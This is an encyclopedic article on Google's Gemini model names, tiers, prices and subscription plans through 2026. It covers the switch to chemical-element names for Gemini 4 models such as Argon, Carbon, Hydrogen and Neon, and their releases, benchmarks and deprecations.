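# Google's change from Pro and Flash to chemical-element names for Gemini 4

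## Gemini's model names and subscription plans before Gemini 4

Gemini is Google's family of artificial intelligence models. The models answer questions, write text and code, and take in images, audio and video as well as words. Most people know them from the Gemini app, Google's consumer chatbot on the web and on phones. Developers use them through the Gemini API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send requests to a model and receive answers.

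Google announced the first Gemini models in December 2023. Until it switched to chemical-element names for Gemini 4 in autumn 2026, it named nearly every general-purpose model with a number and a word such as Pro or Flash. It also sold subscriptions to the Gemini app, two of which had names containing words it had already used for models.

### How a Gemini name was built

A name such as Gemini 2.5 Flash had three parts: the family (Gemini), the generation (2.5) and the tier (Flash), which indicated the model's strength, speed and price relative to others in the range. Google sometimes added a term for a special job, as in Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, which turns text into speech.

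Google (2024) explained the name *Gemini* in a blog post. The word is Latin for "twins", and Jeff Dean, one of the project's two technical leads, was thinking of Brain and DeepMind, the two research groups that merged in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind. The name was also inspired by Project Gemini, NASA's programme of two-person spaceflights in the 1960s.

Gemini's tier names originally referred to model sizes. At the launch on 6 December 2023, Google described Ultra as its largest and most capable model, for highly complex tasks, Pro as its best model for "scaling across a wide range of tasks", and Nano as its most efficient model for tasks on devices such as phones (9to5Google, 2023). In *Bard gets its biggest upgrade yet with Gemini*, Hsiao (2023) announced that Google was adding Pro to Bard immediately and planned to add Ultra early the next year in a version called Bard Advanced.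 Bard later became the Gemini app.

Oriol Vinyals, the second technical lead, recalled in the 2024 post that the team had discussed naming models after stars, "as there are quite a few of different sizes, like our models". Star names could have indicated a model's relative size, as Ultra, Pro and Nano did, at least to readers who knew which stars were bigger.

Google added Flash to the 1.5 generation in May 2024. It dates the model's API preview to 10 May and its general release to 23 May. Flash was meant to give quick answers at a low price without losing too much ability. Google then added a lower tier, Flash-Lite, releasing a preview of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on 5 February 2025 and the finished version on 25 February. It described Flash-Lite as a model for speed, scale and low cost. With the 2.5 generation, later in 2025, the API had a regular set of three models. Google described 2.5 Pro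 as its most advanced model for complex tasks, 2.5 Flash as the best value for large volumes of work that still needs reasoning, and 2.5 Flash-Lite as the fastest and cheapest of the family.

Pro moved from the middle of the Gemini range to the top without changing its name. In December 2023 it was the middle size, and Google described the first version in the API as a balance of capability and efficiency. Google then dropped Ultra from the range; its API release notes, which go back to the same month, list no Gemini model of that name. By June 2025 Google described 2.5 Pro as its most powerful model.

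The labels in the app were even less regular. When Gemini 3 Pro arrived there in November 2025, users selected it by choosing "Thinking" in the model menu. A month later, according to Google's *Release Notes* for the app, "Fast" and "Thinking" both selected Gemini 3 Flash, and Gemini 3 Pro had moved to a new option, "Pro". By May 2026, Google was telling users to select "3.5 Flash", a label that included the version number.

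### Tokens, API tiers and previews

Developers who use the API pay by the token, the unit of text in which Google measures a model's work. A token is roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word, by the rule of thumb in Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026). Google charges one price for the tokens that a program sends in and a higher one for the tokens that the model produces, which include those it spends on reasoning before it answers. In May 2026 Google listed these prices for its Gemini 3 text models:

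| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | On the free tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (prompts up to 200,000 tokens) | $2.00 | $12.00 | No |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | $0.50 | $3.00 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 | $1.50 | Yes |

A request that sends 1,500 words and gets 750 back uses about 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. It costs about 1.6 cents with 3.1 Pro and about 0.2 cents with 3.1 Flash-Lite, not counting any reasoning tokens. The difference hardly matters for one request, but a company that makes millions of them may choose its model based on price.

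The API has a free tier and a paid tier. On the free tier, developers pay nothing for tokens, but they get only certain models, and Google may use what they send to improve its products. The paid tier has higher limits and the most advanced models, and Google does not use what developers send to improve its products. Gemini 2.5 Pro was available on both tiers, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was available only on the paid tier.

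A model's stage of release matters to developers too. Google advises developers to use a stable model, which seldom changes, for most finished products. A preview model may have tighter limits, and Google can withdraw it with two weeks' notice. Google gave less notice for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, announcing on 26 February 2026 that it would shut the model down on 9 March, eleven days later. A developer pointed out the discrepancy in the forum thread *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026), and another complained there that the replacement was worse at writing, especially humour.

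Tier names also let developers move to a tier's newest model without changing their programs. Google sent requests for "gemini-flash-latest" to the newest Flash model, and on 19 May 2026 it pointed that name to Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### The range in summer 2026

Google updated its tiers at different times. It released four Flash models in 106 days (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*) without updating the Pro tier. The dates below are API release dates.

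| Model | Release date | Stage in early September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | Preview |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 May 2026 (preview 3 March) | Stable |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | Stable |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 21 July 2026 | Stable |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | Stable |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | Stable |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | Stable |
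| Gemini 3.5 Pro | Expected June 2026 | Not released |

When Google presented Gemini 3.5 Flash at its I/O developer conference in May, it expected to launch 3.5 Pro in June, according to Android Central's *Google thinks Gemini 3.5 Flash can finally make AI agents more useful*, but it did not launch the model that month. On 16 July Bloomberg reported that 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule, according to PYMNTS's *Google Gemini Launch Delayed as Tech Falls Short of Internal Goals* (2026). Southern's *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports* (2026), citing the same story, attributes the delay partly to coding problems. Five days after Bloomberg's report, Google launched 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, but 3.5 Pro was still missing, according to the headline of iClarified's *Google Introduces Gemini 3.6 Flash, Flash-Lite, and Flash Cyber* (2026).

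In August the research firm SemiAnalysis suggested that Google might have shelved 3.5 Pro altogether and might start promoting Gemini 4 early to cover the gap. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported this on 11 August in *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026). The article also said that a user had found 3.5 Pro in July on Arena, a site for comparing models, but that it disappeared after half an hour. On 3 September Google's website still listed the model as "coming soon".

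Shao gives the fullest explanation, citing *Wall Street Journal* reporting. Google discarded internal candidates for 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough on Flash. Flash models also take less computing capacity to modify, so several research teams could test changes to them at once, while each change to a Pro model used more of the scarce capacity. This evidence about Google's internal decisions is second-hand, but it would explain both the missing Pro model and the quick succession of Flash version numbers.

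### What a higher number told a buyer

By September 2026, Google's newest Flash model was 3.8 and its newest Pro model was 3.1. People could not reliably tell from the names which was stronger, because 3.8 Flash had the higher number but 3.1 Pro belonged to the higher tier.

The version number marked successive releases within a tier. *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), Google DeepMind's technical summary of the model, states that Google built 3.8 Flash on 3.7 Flash. A buyer could conclude that 3.8 Flash was newer than 3.6 Flash and probably better, and Google described 3.8 Flash as its most intelligent Flash model. Between models with the same number, a buyer could expect Pro to be more capable and more expensive than Flash, and Flash more so than Flash-Lite. But no number in the summer range had all three tiers. Version 3.1 had Pro and Flash-Lite, 3.5 had Flash and Flash-Lite, and 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8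 had only Flash.

Buyers had to look at test results to compare 3.8 Flash with 3.1 Pro, and these mostly favoured Flash. In May, 3.5 Flash had already beaten 3.1 Pro on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, where it scored 76.2%, and on GDPval-AA, a test of practical work tasks, according to Neowin's *Google announces Gemini 3.5 Flash, its "strongest" coding model yet* (2026). In September, 3.8 Flash was Google's highest-scoring model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely followed measure of model performance, but ranked only tenth among all companies' models. Its introductory price of 75 cents per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens was well under half of what Google had listed for 3.1 Pro in May.

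Not every customer accepted that Flash had replaced Pro. Tuffin (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon is for cyber defenders only*, describes a discussion on the forum Hacker News started by a developer whose firm uses Gemini to process millions of cases, each with documents totaling hundreds of thousands of tokens. He agreed that the newer Flash models beat the old Pro models on benchmarks, but found them worse at applying convoluted rules to very long documents, where he needed the right answer the first time. Another commenter answered that "Flash is the new Pro", and a third found 3.8 Flash better than 3.1 Pro when Flash was set to its high thinking level, which makes it reason more before it answers. These are a few people's impressions of their own work, but the first developer's complaint is reasonable, because a good average score on coding tests does not establish that a model can handle a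 thousand-page file.

From 18 September, Google limited the 2.5 models to people who were already using them, so 3.1 Pro Preview was the only Pro model available to new users.

The tier name was also only a loose guide to cost. Input cost 30 cents per million tokens for 2.5 Flash, 50 cents for 3 Flash and 75 cents for 3.8 Flash. Even models with the same token prices could differ in cost per task. Shao cites a finding by Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the index, that 3.8 Flash at high reasoning cost about 40% more per task than 3.7 Flash. Their token prices were identical, but 3.8 Flash produced more tokens and took more steps.

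### The free plan, Google AI Plus, AI Pro and AI Ultra

People who use the Gemini app do not pay by the token. They use it free with a Google account or take out a monthly subscription, which buys more use, more features and more online storage. These were the US prices in autumn 2026, from Google's *Get more out of Gemini*:

| Plan | Price per month | Usage limit in the app | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
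| Free | $0 | Basic allowance | 15 GB |
| Google AI Plus | $4.99 | 2 times Free | 400 GB |
| Google AI Pro | $19.99 | 4 times Free | 5 TB |
| Google AI Ultra | $99.99 or $199.99 | 5 or 20 times AI Pro | From 20 TB |

If the multiples are exact, the most expensive plan allows 80 times as much use as the free one. In May 2026, Google replaced daily prompt limits with limits on computing use (Google, 2026), so a long chat or a complex coding request uses up more of the allowance than a simple question. The allowance refreshes every five hours until the user reaches a weekly cap.

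This set of plans was fairly new. Google had started with a single subscription, AI Premium, according to TechCabal's *Google's new AI subscription plans explained*. AI Plus reached the United States on 27 January 2026 at $7.99, according to Android Central's *Google is finally bringing a cheaper AI Plus subscription to the US*. Google cut the price to $4.99 on 8 June, as 9to5Google reported in *Google AI Plus gets price drop to $4.99 and storage bump* (2026). Google introduced the $100 version of AI Ultra in May, when it also lowered the price of the top version from $250 to $200. None of these subscriptions includes use of the API, according to Puter, so a developer who subscribes to AI Pro still pays separately for the tokens their programs use.

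"Pro" and "Ultra" therefore each had two meanings. Gemini 3.1 Pro was a model and Google AI Pro was a subscription, and a person could use one without the other. In November 2025, Google made Gemini 3 Pro available to everyone in the app, including people who paid nothing, with higher limits for paying subscribers. An AI Pro subscriber, meanwhile, could use Flash all day. Google often dropped the "AI" from the plan's name, which made the model and the subscription easy to confuse. In autumn 2026, for example, a banner above *Get more out of Gemini* offered college students "a free Pro plan for one year". The mismatch was greater with Ultra, because AI Ultra subscribers in summer 2026 paid $100 or $200 a month although Google offered no Gemini model called Ultra and the highest tier name in the model range was Pro.

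## Argon, the first Gemini named after an element

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on Wednesday 30 September 2026, when its newest Pro model was still the 3.1 preview. The name kept the usual family and generation but replaced the tier with a chemical element. Koray Kavukcuoglu (2026), Google's chief AI architect, introduced it in *Gemini 4 Argon* as "our frontier model for real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense". A frontier model is one at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. Moon (2026), in *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*, reported that Google had also trained it for creative writing.

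Most people could not use Argon for another two weeks. Google does not appear to have explained the name, either then or since.

### Who had Argon in the first two weeks

Google first gave Argon to trusted testers and cyber defenders (HelenTech, 2026, *Google、新 AI モデル「Gemini 4 Argon」を発表。開発や法務・金融、サイバー防御向けに限定提供*). The defenders got it through the Fairwind Program, a limited-access initiative by Google DeepMind and Google Cloud (Kitson, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model*). Google planned to begin the wider release with paying API customers and Google AI Ultra subscribers (Kanchwala, 2026, *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*), but gave no date beyond "soon" (Schenck, 2026, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*).

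Google wanted to keep hackers from misusing Argon, according to *غوغل تحجب «جيميناي 4 أرغون» عن العامة* (2026), an AFP report in the Emirati newspaper البيان. Kavukcuoglu argued in the announcement that releasing abilities at this level safely required a phased approach. The worry arose from what Google had trained Argon to do. According to HelenTech, the model could find serious flaws in software, confirm that they were real and write patches for them, all on its own. A bank's security team can use those skills to repair its systems, but a criminal can use the first two to break into them. Giving defenders access first allows them some time to make repairs, although their head start turned out to be thirteen days, which is not long for a large organisation to patch its software.

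Google also gave the defenders and its own internal teams a version of Argon without the cyber guardrails, which limit what the model will do when someone asks for help with hacking. The version later released to the public had these guardrails. Google's previous model for this work, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, had its purpose in its name, but the press reports give no separate name for the unguarded Argon. The name "Argon" therefore covered two versions that would respond differently to the same request.

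Google said it would voluntarily give the US government early access to the model and collect testers' comments before releasing it widely. البيان reports that technology executives had met President Trump at the White House the day before the announcement and signed a voluntary agreement to monitor the risks of their AI systems. It also reports that in June the government had briefly forced Anthropic, one of Google's main rivals, to suspend public access to its Claude Mythos and Claude Fable models, before settling on a voluntary review of the most powerful models ahead of release. Google's approach was not new, since Anthropic had already restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a limited number of trusted organisations.

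### The work Google had in mind

Google designed Argon for long, complex jobs in software engineering, law, finance and cybersecurity, according to Kitson. It raised the maximum output per response from 64,000 tokens to a million, or from about 48,000 English words to about 750,000. Few people want an answer that long, but reasoning also counts as output, so Argon could reason at much greater length about a hard problem before it had to stop.

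Google published test results with the announcement, including these:

| Test | What it measures | Argon's result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long software development tasks close to real work | 77.9% |
| AutomationBench | Automating business processes | 51.3%, first place |
| LVBench | Understanding long videos | 91.7% |
| CWE-bench v1 | Repairing security flaws in software | 68%, tied for first place |

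Argon also came first on the Vals Index, which combines tests of finance, coding, legal and tax work. Schenck thought its clearest win was on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, a test of long legal assignments. Schenck concluded that Argon had an edge in many areas but was not far ahead of its competitors. That seems fair, given that Google chose which tests to show.

Google compared Argon with an earlier model, 3.8 Flash Cyber, on two security tests. In Google's own benchmark, models look for flaws in complex programs written in 20 programming languages. In the other test, from the security company Wiz, models simulate a break-in by probing a live system without seeing its source code. Google reported that Argon was better than 3.8 Flash Cyber at mapping what could be attacked, identifying the weak points and writing code to demonstrate them.

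### The release of 13 October

Google released Argon more widely on Tuesday 13 October. Kavukcuoglu's second *Gemini 4 Argon* post (2026) offered it to "developers, enterprises, scientists, and consumers". The page title overstated this by describing the model as "now available for everyone". In the Gemini app, only Google AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers got it, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026), and developers needed the paid tier of the API. Access was still broader than Google had planned two weeks earlier, when AI Ultra subscribers were to get the model first.

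Google also began to promote Argon for everyday use. *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* (Oberoi, 2026) reports Google's claims that the model wrote clearly, with less hedging and repetition and fewer clichés, and that it followed style instructions better than any earlier Gemini, so a user who wanted formal emails and casual social media posts would not have to keep reminding it. Google said its staff had been using Argon to solve engineering problems, repair security flaws, and look for breakthroughs in quantum computing, nuclear fusion and the life sciences.

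Google gave figures for one of its claims about its own use of Argon. It said that teams using Argon in Google Antigravity, its software for building programs with AI agents, increased their agents' code submissions by more than 35%, while code rollbacks fell by nearly a third. A rollback removes a change that has caused trouble, so the drop suggests that the extra code was not simply worse. But the teams that adopted Argon first may have differed from the rest, and the reports of the figures mention no comparison group.

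The fear of misuse that had held the model back in September also shaped the launch. Google said that Argon refused requests for malicious code and for instructions involving dangerous biological materials, and that it was designed to ask a person for approval when it met an obstacle instead of looking for an unsafe workaround. Oberoi points out that these results came from Google's own testing. Google limited the version without cyber guardrails to the Fairwind Program, which it expanded the same day to hundreds more partners.

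Google wanted to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it released Gemini 4 Argon after months of delays and a change of leadership at Google DeepMind, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The report puts the release on a Wednesday, but Google's posts are dated Tuesday. Gemini 3.5 Pro accounts for at least some of the delay. Google said in September that it no longer planned to release that model, according to The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* (2026).

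Other reports support Reuters's account of the competition. On the call about Alphabet's second-quarter results, chief executive Sundar Pichai said he was confident that Gemini models would keep their leading position. But in August SemiAnalysis placed Google eighth among AI laboratories on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind the makers of Muse Spark 1.2 and Grok 4.5 and the leading Chinese open-source laboratories, as 凤凰网 reported. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had both appeared in the few days before Google announced Argon. Reuters described the delays, the change of leadership and the rivalry with the two companies as the background to the release, but the quoted passage does not mention the choice of name.

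### No known explanation for the name

Google does not appear to have said publicly why it chose chemical elements, why Argon came first or why it dropped Pro and Flash. Schenck's coverage of the September announcement, Oberoi's coverage of the October release and the AFP article, which quotes Kavukcuoglu on the restricted access, include no explanation. Oberoi reports that Google looked forward to introducing "the rest of the Gemini 4 family", but not what those models would be called.

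Google explained the name *Gemini* in a 2024 post. According to the post, the project's placeholder name had been Titan, after Saturn's largest moon. Jeff Dean was not a great fan of it, but it gave him the idea of taking a name from space. The post came out the year after the first Gemini models, so Google may yet publish a similar one about the element names.

Until Google gives its reasons for the change, any explanation is a guess. Google may have wanted to drop the Pro name after failing to deliver 3.5 Pro, to stop people confusing Pro models with Pro subscriptions, or to escape a ranking in which a new Flash model could outscore the current Pro. Each of these reasons fits the events of 2026, but Google is not known to have confirmed any of them. The word "argon" does little to explain the choice. Argon is element 18, so Google did not start at the beginning of the periodic table. The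 name comes from a Greek word for "idle", because the gas hardly reacts with anything, which makes it an odd choice for a model built for long, hard jobs.

By 6 December, 自由時報's *Google Gemini 4新模型代號曝光！命名來自元素週期表；傳籌備Ultra旗艦模型* (2026) had stated in its headline that the Gemini 4 names came from the periodic table. The headline doesn't explain why Google chose element names, and the pattern may not last. The Taiwanese newspaper also reported that the unannounced names Gluon, Krypton, Cobalt, Helium and Ultra had surfaced in leaked code and test information. A gluon is a subatomic particle, not an element, and Ultra was the name of the top tier in 2023. This is weak evidence, because names in leaked code often never reach a product. But if Google does release a Gemini 4 Ultra, any explanation that assumes it has given up tier names for good will be wrong.

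### Argon and Gemini 3.1 Pro

The launch reports do not show Google calling Argon the successor to Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to Schenck, Google presented Argon as its most capable model to date, which placed it above 3.1 Pro but left open whether it would replace that model in the app or the API. Argon appears to have filled the gap that 3.5 Pro left at the top of the range, but this is an inference from the order of events. If Google had called the model Gemini 4 Pro, the connection would have been clear, and customers using 3.1 Pro would have known which model to try next.

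For the first two weeks, the two models had almost entirely separate users. *Gemini 4 Argon is for cyber defenders only* reports that on 30 September, Google's page of API retirement dates still listed Gemini 3.1 Pro as a preview, with no shutdown date, and did not list Argon. Google was advising developers to use 3.8 Flash or 3.5 Flash-Lite for new projects. A developer who wanted a Pro model could therefore start with a seven-month-old preview or wait for Argon without knowing how long that would take.

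From 13 October, developers on the paid tier could choose Argon at an introductory price no higher than that of 3.1 Pro. The reports of Argon's release contain no mention of 3.1 Pro being withdrawn, so both were probably available in the API for the rest of the month.

Some customers cared more about a model's stage of release than about its name. The Hacker News developer with millions of long case files could not use 3.1 Pro for work subject to US restrictions because it was still a preview. He also believed Google would retire 2.5 Pro in October, but Tuffin found no such date on Google's API page and suggested the developer might have been reading the schedule for a different Google service. When Google announced Argon, the first comments on Hacker News were about its price and Google's record of shipping models, and another user asked Google to keep its old, generally available Pro model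 running until a new one was generally available.

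## How Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon took over from earlier models

In November 2026 Google released three more Gemini 4 models to developers: Carbon on the 10th, Hydrogen on the 12th and Neon on the 18th. Counting Argon, Google had released four models in 36 days. By Shao's count, the previous four Flash models had taken 106 days.

The new names did not indicate which older model each one replaced, and the replacements differed between the Gemini app and the API. According to press reports, Neon replaced Argon in the app. From 15 December, Google will send API requests for Argon to Carbon. Google does not appear to have named a successor to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

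### Carbon

In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model on 28 October as Google's strongest, with particular strengths in cybersecurity and long tasks. As with Argon, a group of cyber defenders got it first. Google opened Carbon to other customers thirteen days later, on 10 November, according to Simon Willison, a developer who tests new models on his weblog.

Google also offered a less restricted version of Carbon for defensive security work through the Fairwind Program. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list it as gemini-4-carbon-cyber-permissive. They also list an Argon version with the same ending, so by mid-November the unguarded Argon had a separate name, which it lacked in the September press reports.

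When Google released Argon to developers on 13 October, it described the model in its API changelog as "our most capable model". Four weeks later it described Carbon as "our most capable reasoning model", in the entry that Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reproduces. Google intended Carbon for sustained coding, office work that mixes text with images and other material, scientific reasoning and cyber defence.

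Google compared Carbon with the earlier Argon, not with 3.1 Pro. Argon and Carbon cost the same per token, which led Willison to ask why Google needed both. Google answered that Argon responded faster and used fewer tokens per turn. Digital Matters' *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Is Generally Available* (2026), a small blog's guide for developers, relays similar advice from Google's documentation that Argon could handle most advanced long tasks and Carbon was for the hardest debugging, science and security work.

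The difference in ability was large on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where Carbon scored 60 and Argon 50.

### What the Intelligence Index measures

Google used this index to present all three November models. It combines nine tests in four categories, each of which counts for a quarter of the score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives these weights for version 5.0.1:

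| Category | Tests and their share of the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | Business projects with thousands of source files (15%); tasks across several business apps (5%); questions about long professional documents (5%) |
| Coding | Changes to open-source programs (15%); computer tasks done by typing commands (10%) |
| Science | Scientific tasks done by typing commands (15%); hard problems with numerical or symbolic answers (10%) |
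| General | Factual questions, with part of the score for not making answers up (15%); difficult knowledge and reasoning questions (10%) |

The index is a weighted average of results in four categories. A model that scored four points higher than another in one category and the same in the other three would finish one point ahead overall. A ten-point lead like Carbon's over Argon therefore requires either a very large advantage in one category or a solid advantage in several.

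Argon's score of 50 comes from reports of 12 November, and Carbon's 60 comes from a Google slide dated 18 November. Hydrogen scored 54 in both, so the scale probably did not change between the two dates.

The tests are mostly in English and mostly text. Artificial Analysis measures speech, visual reasoning and other languages separately, and it warns that the index may not suit every use. For example, the Hacker News developer who needed a model to apply convoluted rules to enormous case files would learn little from the overall score, because the closest test, on long professional PDFs, makes up only 5% of it.

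### Hydrogen

Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, called Hydrogen, the second November model, "our daily driver for agentic workflows". In an agentic workflow, a model carries out a job in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor, without waiting for a person to approve each step. Google also gave Hydrogen to free users and built it into Google Search, so it was the Gemini 4 model most people were likely to use.

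This time Google named the older model it had in mind, which was Gemini 3.8 Flash. HelenTech's *Google、新 AI モデル「Gemini 4 Hydrogen」を発表* (2026) reports Google's main claims:

| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
|---|---|---|
| Time to complete a task | 2.5 times as long | Faster, at the default thinking level |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 18.2% | 57% |
| Unsupported claims | More than 5 times as many | Less than a fifth as many |

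Terminal-Bench tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. The 18.2% is far below the 76.2% that the older 3.5 Flash scored in May, but 3.5 Flash took version 2.1 of the test, and the later version is evidently much harder. Google also said that Hydrogen was better at carrying on when a tool failed or a search found nothing. All these figures are Google's own, as Digital Matters points out.

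The claimed 2.5-times speed-up applies to Hydrogen's default thinking level, high. Google also added a higher level, xhigh, which produces better results but takes much longer. When Willison gave Hydrogen the test he gives every new model, drawing a pelican riding a bicycle, it took 19 seconds and 5,311 output tokens at high, and 2 minutes 36 seconds and 31,477 tokens at xhigh. Hydrogen scored 51 on the Intelligence Index at high and 54 at xhigh, so developers who choose it for the higher score should not expect the speed-up as well.

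Even at the default level, Hydrogen finished a point ahead of Argon, which had been Google's flagship in the API until two days earlier. But Willison found Hydrogen's drawings at the low, medium and high levels far plainer than those of Argon and Carbon. Google still recommended the two larger models for designing systems and resolving subtle bugs, and Hydrogen for writing code, running tests and checking changes.

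### How Orchestrator divides a task between Carbon and Hydrogen

On the day it released Hydrogen, Google turned that advice into a product called Orchestrator. This option in Google Antigravity's model menu uses both Carbon and Hydrogen on the same job.

Many AI tools use a router, which guesses from the first prompt how hard a task will be and gives the whole task to one model. Google's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Orchestrator* argues that this works badly for long tasks, because different stages need different amounts of thought and nobody can tell in advance which stages will be hard. Orchestrator can change models partway through a task.

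Suppose a developer asks Gemini 4 to add a payment system to an online shop. Carbon analyzes the existing program's structure and writes a plan. Hydrogen then writes the code, updates the software packages the shop depends on and runs the tests. If the tests keep failing for a reason the plan did not cover, Carbon takes over again to find the cause.

Varun Mohan, who leads Antigravity, described this division of work in an interview that Google published on 30 November and that Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* reproduces. He said that on Terminal-Bench 4.0, Orchestrator came close to Carbon's success rate, finished tasks 19% faster and used 24% less of the user's quota. He did not give either success rate, so it is unclear how much accuracy developers lose by using Orchestrator.

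Orchestrator is better evidence of the two models' roles than the launch slogans are. Google would have no reason to bring in Carbon, the slower model, if Hydrogen could plan as well, and using Hydrogen would save little if it were so bad at routine coding that Carbon often had to step in.

### Neon

Neon arrived six days after Hydrogen. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, offered it for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost. Google placed it between Hydrogen and Carbon, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, and compared the three on a slide that Willison describes:

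| | Carbon | Neon | Hydrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for | The hardest long projects and deep research | Deep reasoning in software engineering, knowledge work and science | Speed and efficiency in everyday coding and agentic work |
| Intelligence Index | 60 | 61 | 54 |
| Speed, in rockets out of five | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Highest thinking level | High | Xhigh | Xhigh |

Argon was missing from the slide, although Google was still selling it through the API. Willison wrote that the announcement "pretends that Argon doesn't exist".

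Neon's score of 61 ranked third among all companies' models, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Google's best model had ranked tenth in early September. On a separate Artificial Analysis measure of coding agents, Neon scored 59, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

Neon, the middle model in Google's range, thus had the highest score, but it led Carbon by only one point and did so at xhigh, a level that Carbon does not have. Carbon did better in other comparisons. Willison preferred its drawings to Neon's at low, medium and high. Google also tested how accurately the models could collect data from 1,036 scientific papers, using the F1 score, which rewards both finding the right data and leaving out the wrong data. Carbon was slightly ahead, with 0.65 against Neon's 0.63. Neon is therefore about as capable as Carbon on average, and someone with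 a particular job would have to try both.

The difference in speed is much clearer. Artificial Analysis measured about 110 output tokens per second for Neon and 57 for Carbon, but Neon used about 15% more tokens per task. If only token generation took time, Neon would finish an average task in about 60% of the time Carbon needed.

Willison's drawings at the high thinking level give a rough idea of the wait with each Gemini 4 model:

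| Model | Output tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 20,305 | 4 min 11 s |
| Argon | 17,158 | 2 min 29 s |
| Neon | 9,691 | 1 min 11 s |
| Hydrogen | 5,311 | 19 s |

These are single drawings, so the exact figures mean little, but the order agrees with the speeds on Google's slide. The drawings also support Google's statement that Argon was faster than Carbon.

Google's descriptions of Neon do not match any single old tier. The deep reasoning it promised sounds like a feature of a Pro model. But in the November interview Mohan called Neon "our everyday workhorse", and in August Google had described 3.7 Flash as its "most intelligent workhorse model yet". Hydrogen was the "daily driver". From these phrases, a customer could reasonably have concluded that either Neon or Hydrogen had replaced Flash.

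### Successors in the API

Google publishes its decisions about old models most fully in the API. Google's *Gemini deprecations* calls a model "deprecated" when Google has stopped supporting it and will soon turn it off, and "shut down" once Google has turned it off. During autumn 2026, Google routed requests for several deprecated models to newer ones. A program that requests the old model then gets an answer from the new one, at the new model's price. This routing clearly shows which model Google regards as the replacement.

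Google deprecated Argon on 1 December, seven weeks after the model's general release. From 15 December, developers will no longer be able to select Argon in Google AI Studio, the website where they try out models, and requests for gemini-4-argon will go to Carbon. Argon was still working on 6 December.

Developers do not have to rewrite their programs, because the two models accept requests in the same form and have the same rate limits. But Google warns that Carbon can use more tokens on reasoning, which makes requests slower and more expensive, and advises developers to check how long their programs wait before giving up. In Willison's test, a program with a three-minute limit would have received Argon's pelican but not Carbon's. Google suggests Neon for developers who want quicker answers, but they have to switch to it themselves.

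The retirement of Gemini 2.5 Pro was more surprising. In September Google had promised to keep the 2.5 models running until further notice for existing users. On 2 November it deprecated 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, and since 1 December it has sent requests for 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash, even though Argon and Carbon were both available by then. The Hacker News commenter who had written that "Flash is the new Pro" was right in this case. The change was bad for anyone who shared the other developer's doubts about Flash and long documents, and for anyone with an old program, since 3.8 Flash does not accept some of the settings that 2.5 Pro did.

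Google has not announced the retirement of Gemini 3.1 Pro. It announces the retirement of preview models in its release notes, and neither its changelog up to 13 October nor Releasebot's copy for 27 October to 3 December contains a notice for 3.1 Pro. On 16 November, Google Cloud was still offering 3.1 Pro alongside Carbon, listing both among the models that could use a new discounted service for non-urgent work.

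Google's migration advice does not connect Carbon with 3.1 Pro either. If anything, it links 3.1 Pro to Neon, which Google Cloud announced with guidance for customers moving from "Gemini 3 models". That phrase covers both 3.1 Pro and the Flash models, so it does not identify Neon as the new Pro.

The evidence that Hydrogen is the successor to 3.8 Flash is much stronger. Google released it with a guide for developers moving from 3.8 Flash, which both the API changelog and Google Cloud's release notes mention. Google also made Hydrogen the default model for the Antigravity agent that developers can run through the API.

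Even so, Google has not begun to retire 3.8 Flash, and its continued support for the model throughout November suggests that it was not about to. It made 3.8 Flash available from data centres in Canada and Japan on 9 November and let customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples) from the 20th. On the 23rd, 3.8 Flash was still the default in CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and repairing security flaws, although customers could choose Carbon, Hydrogen or Neon instead. A week later, Google began sending traffic from 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash.

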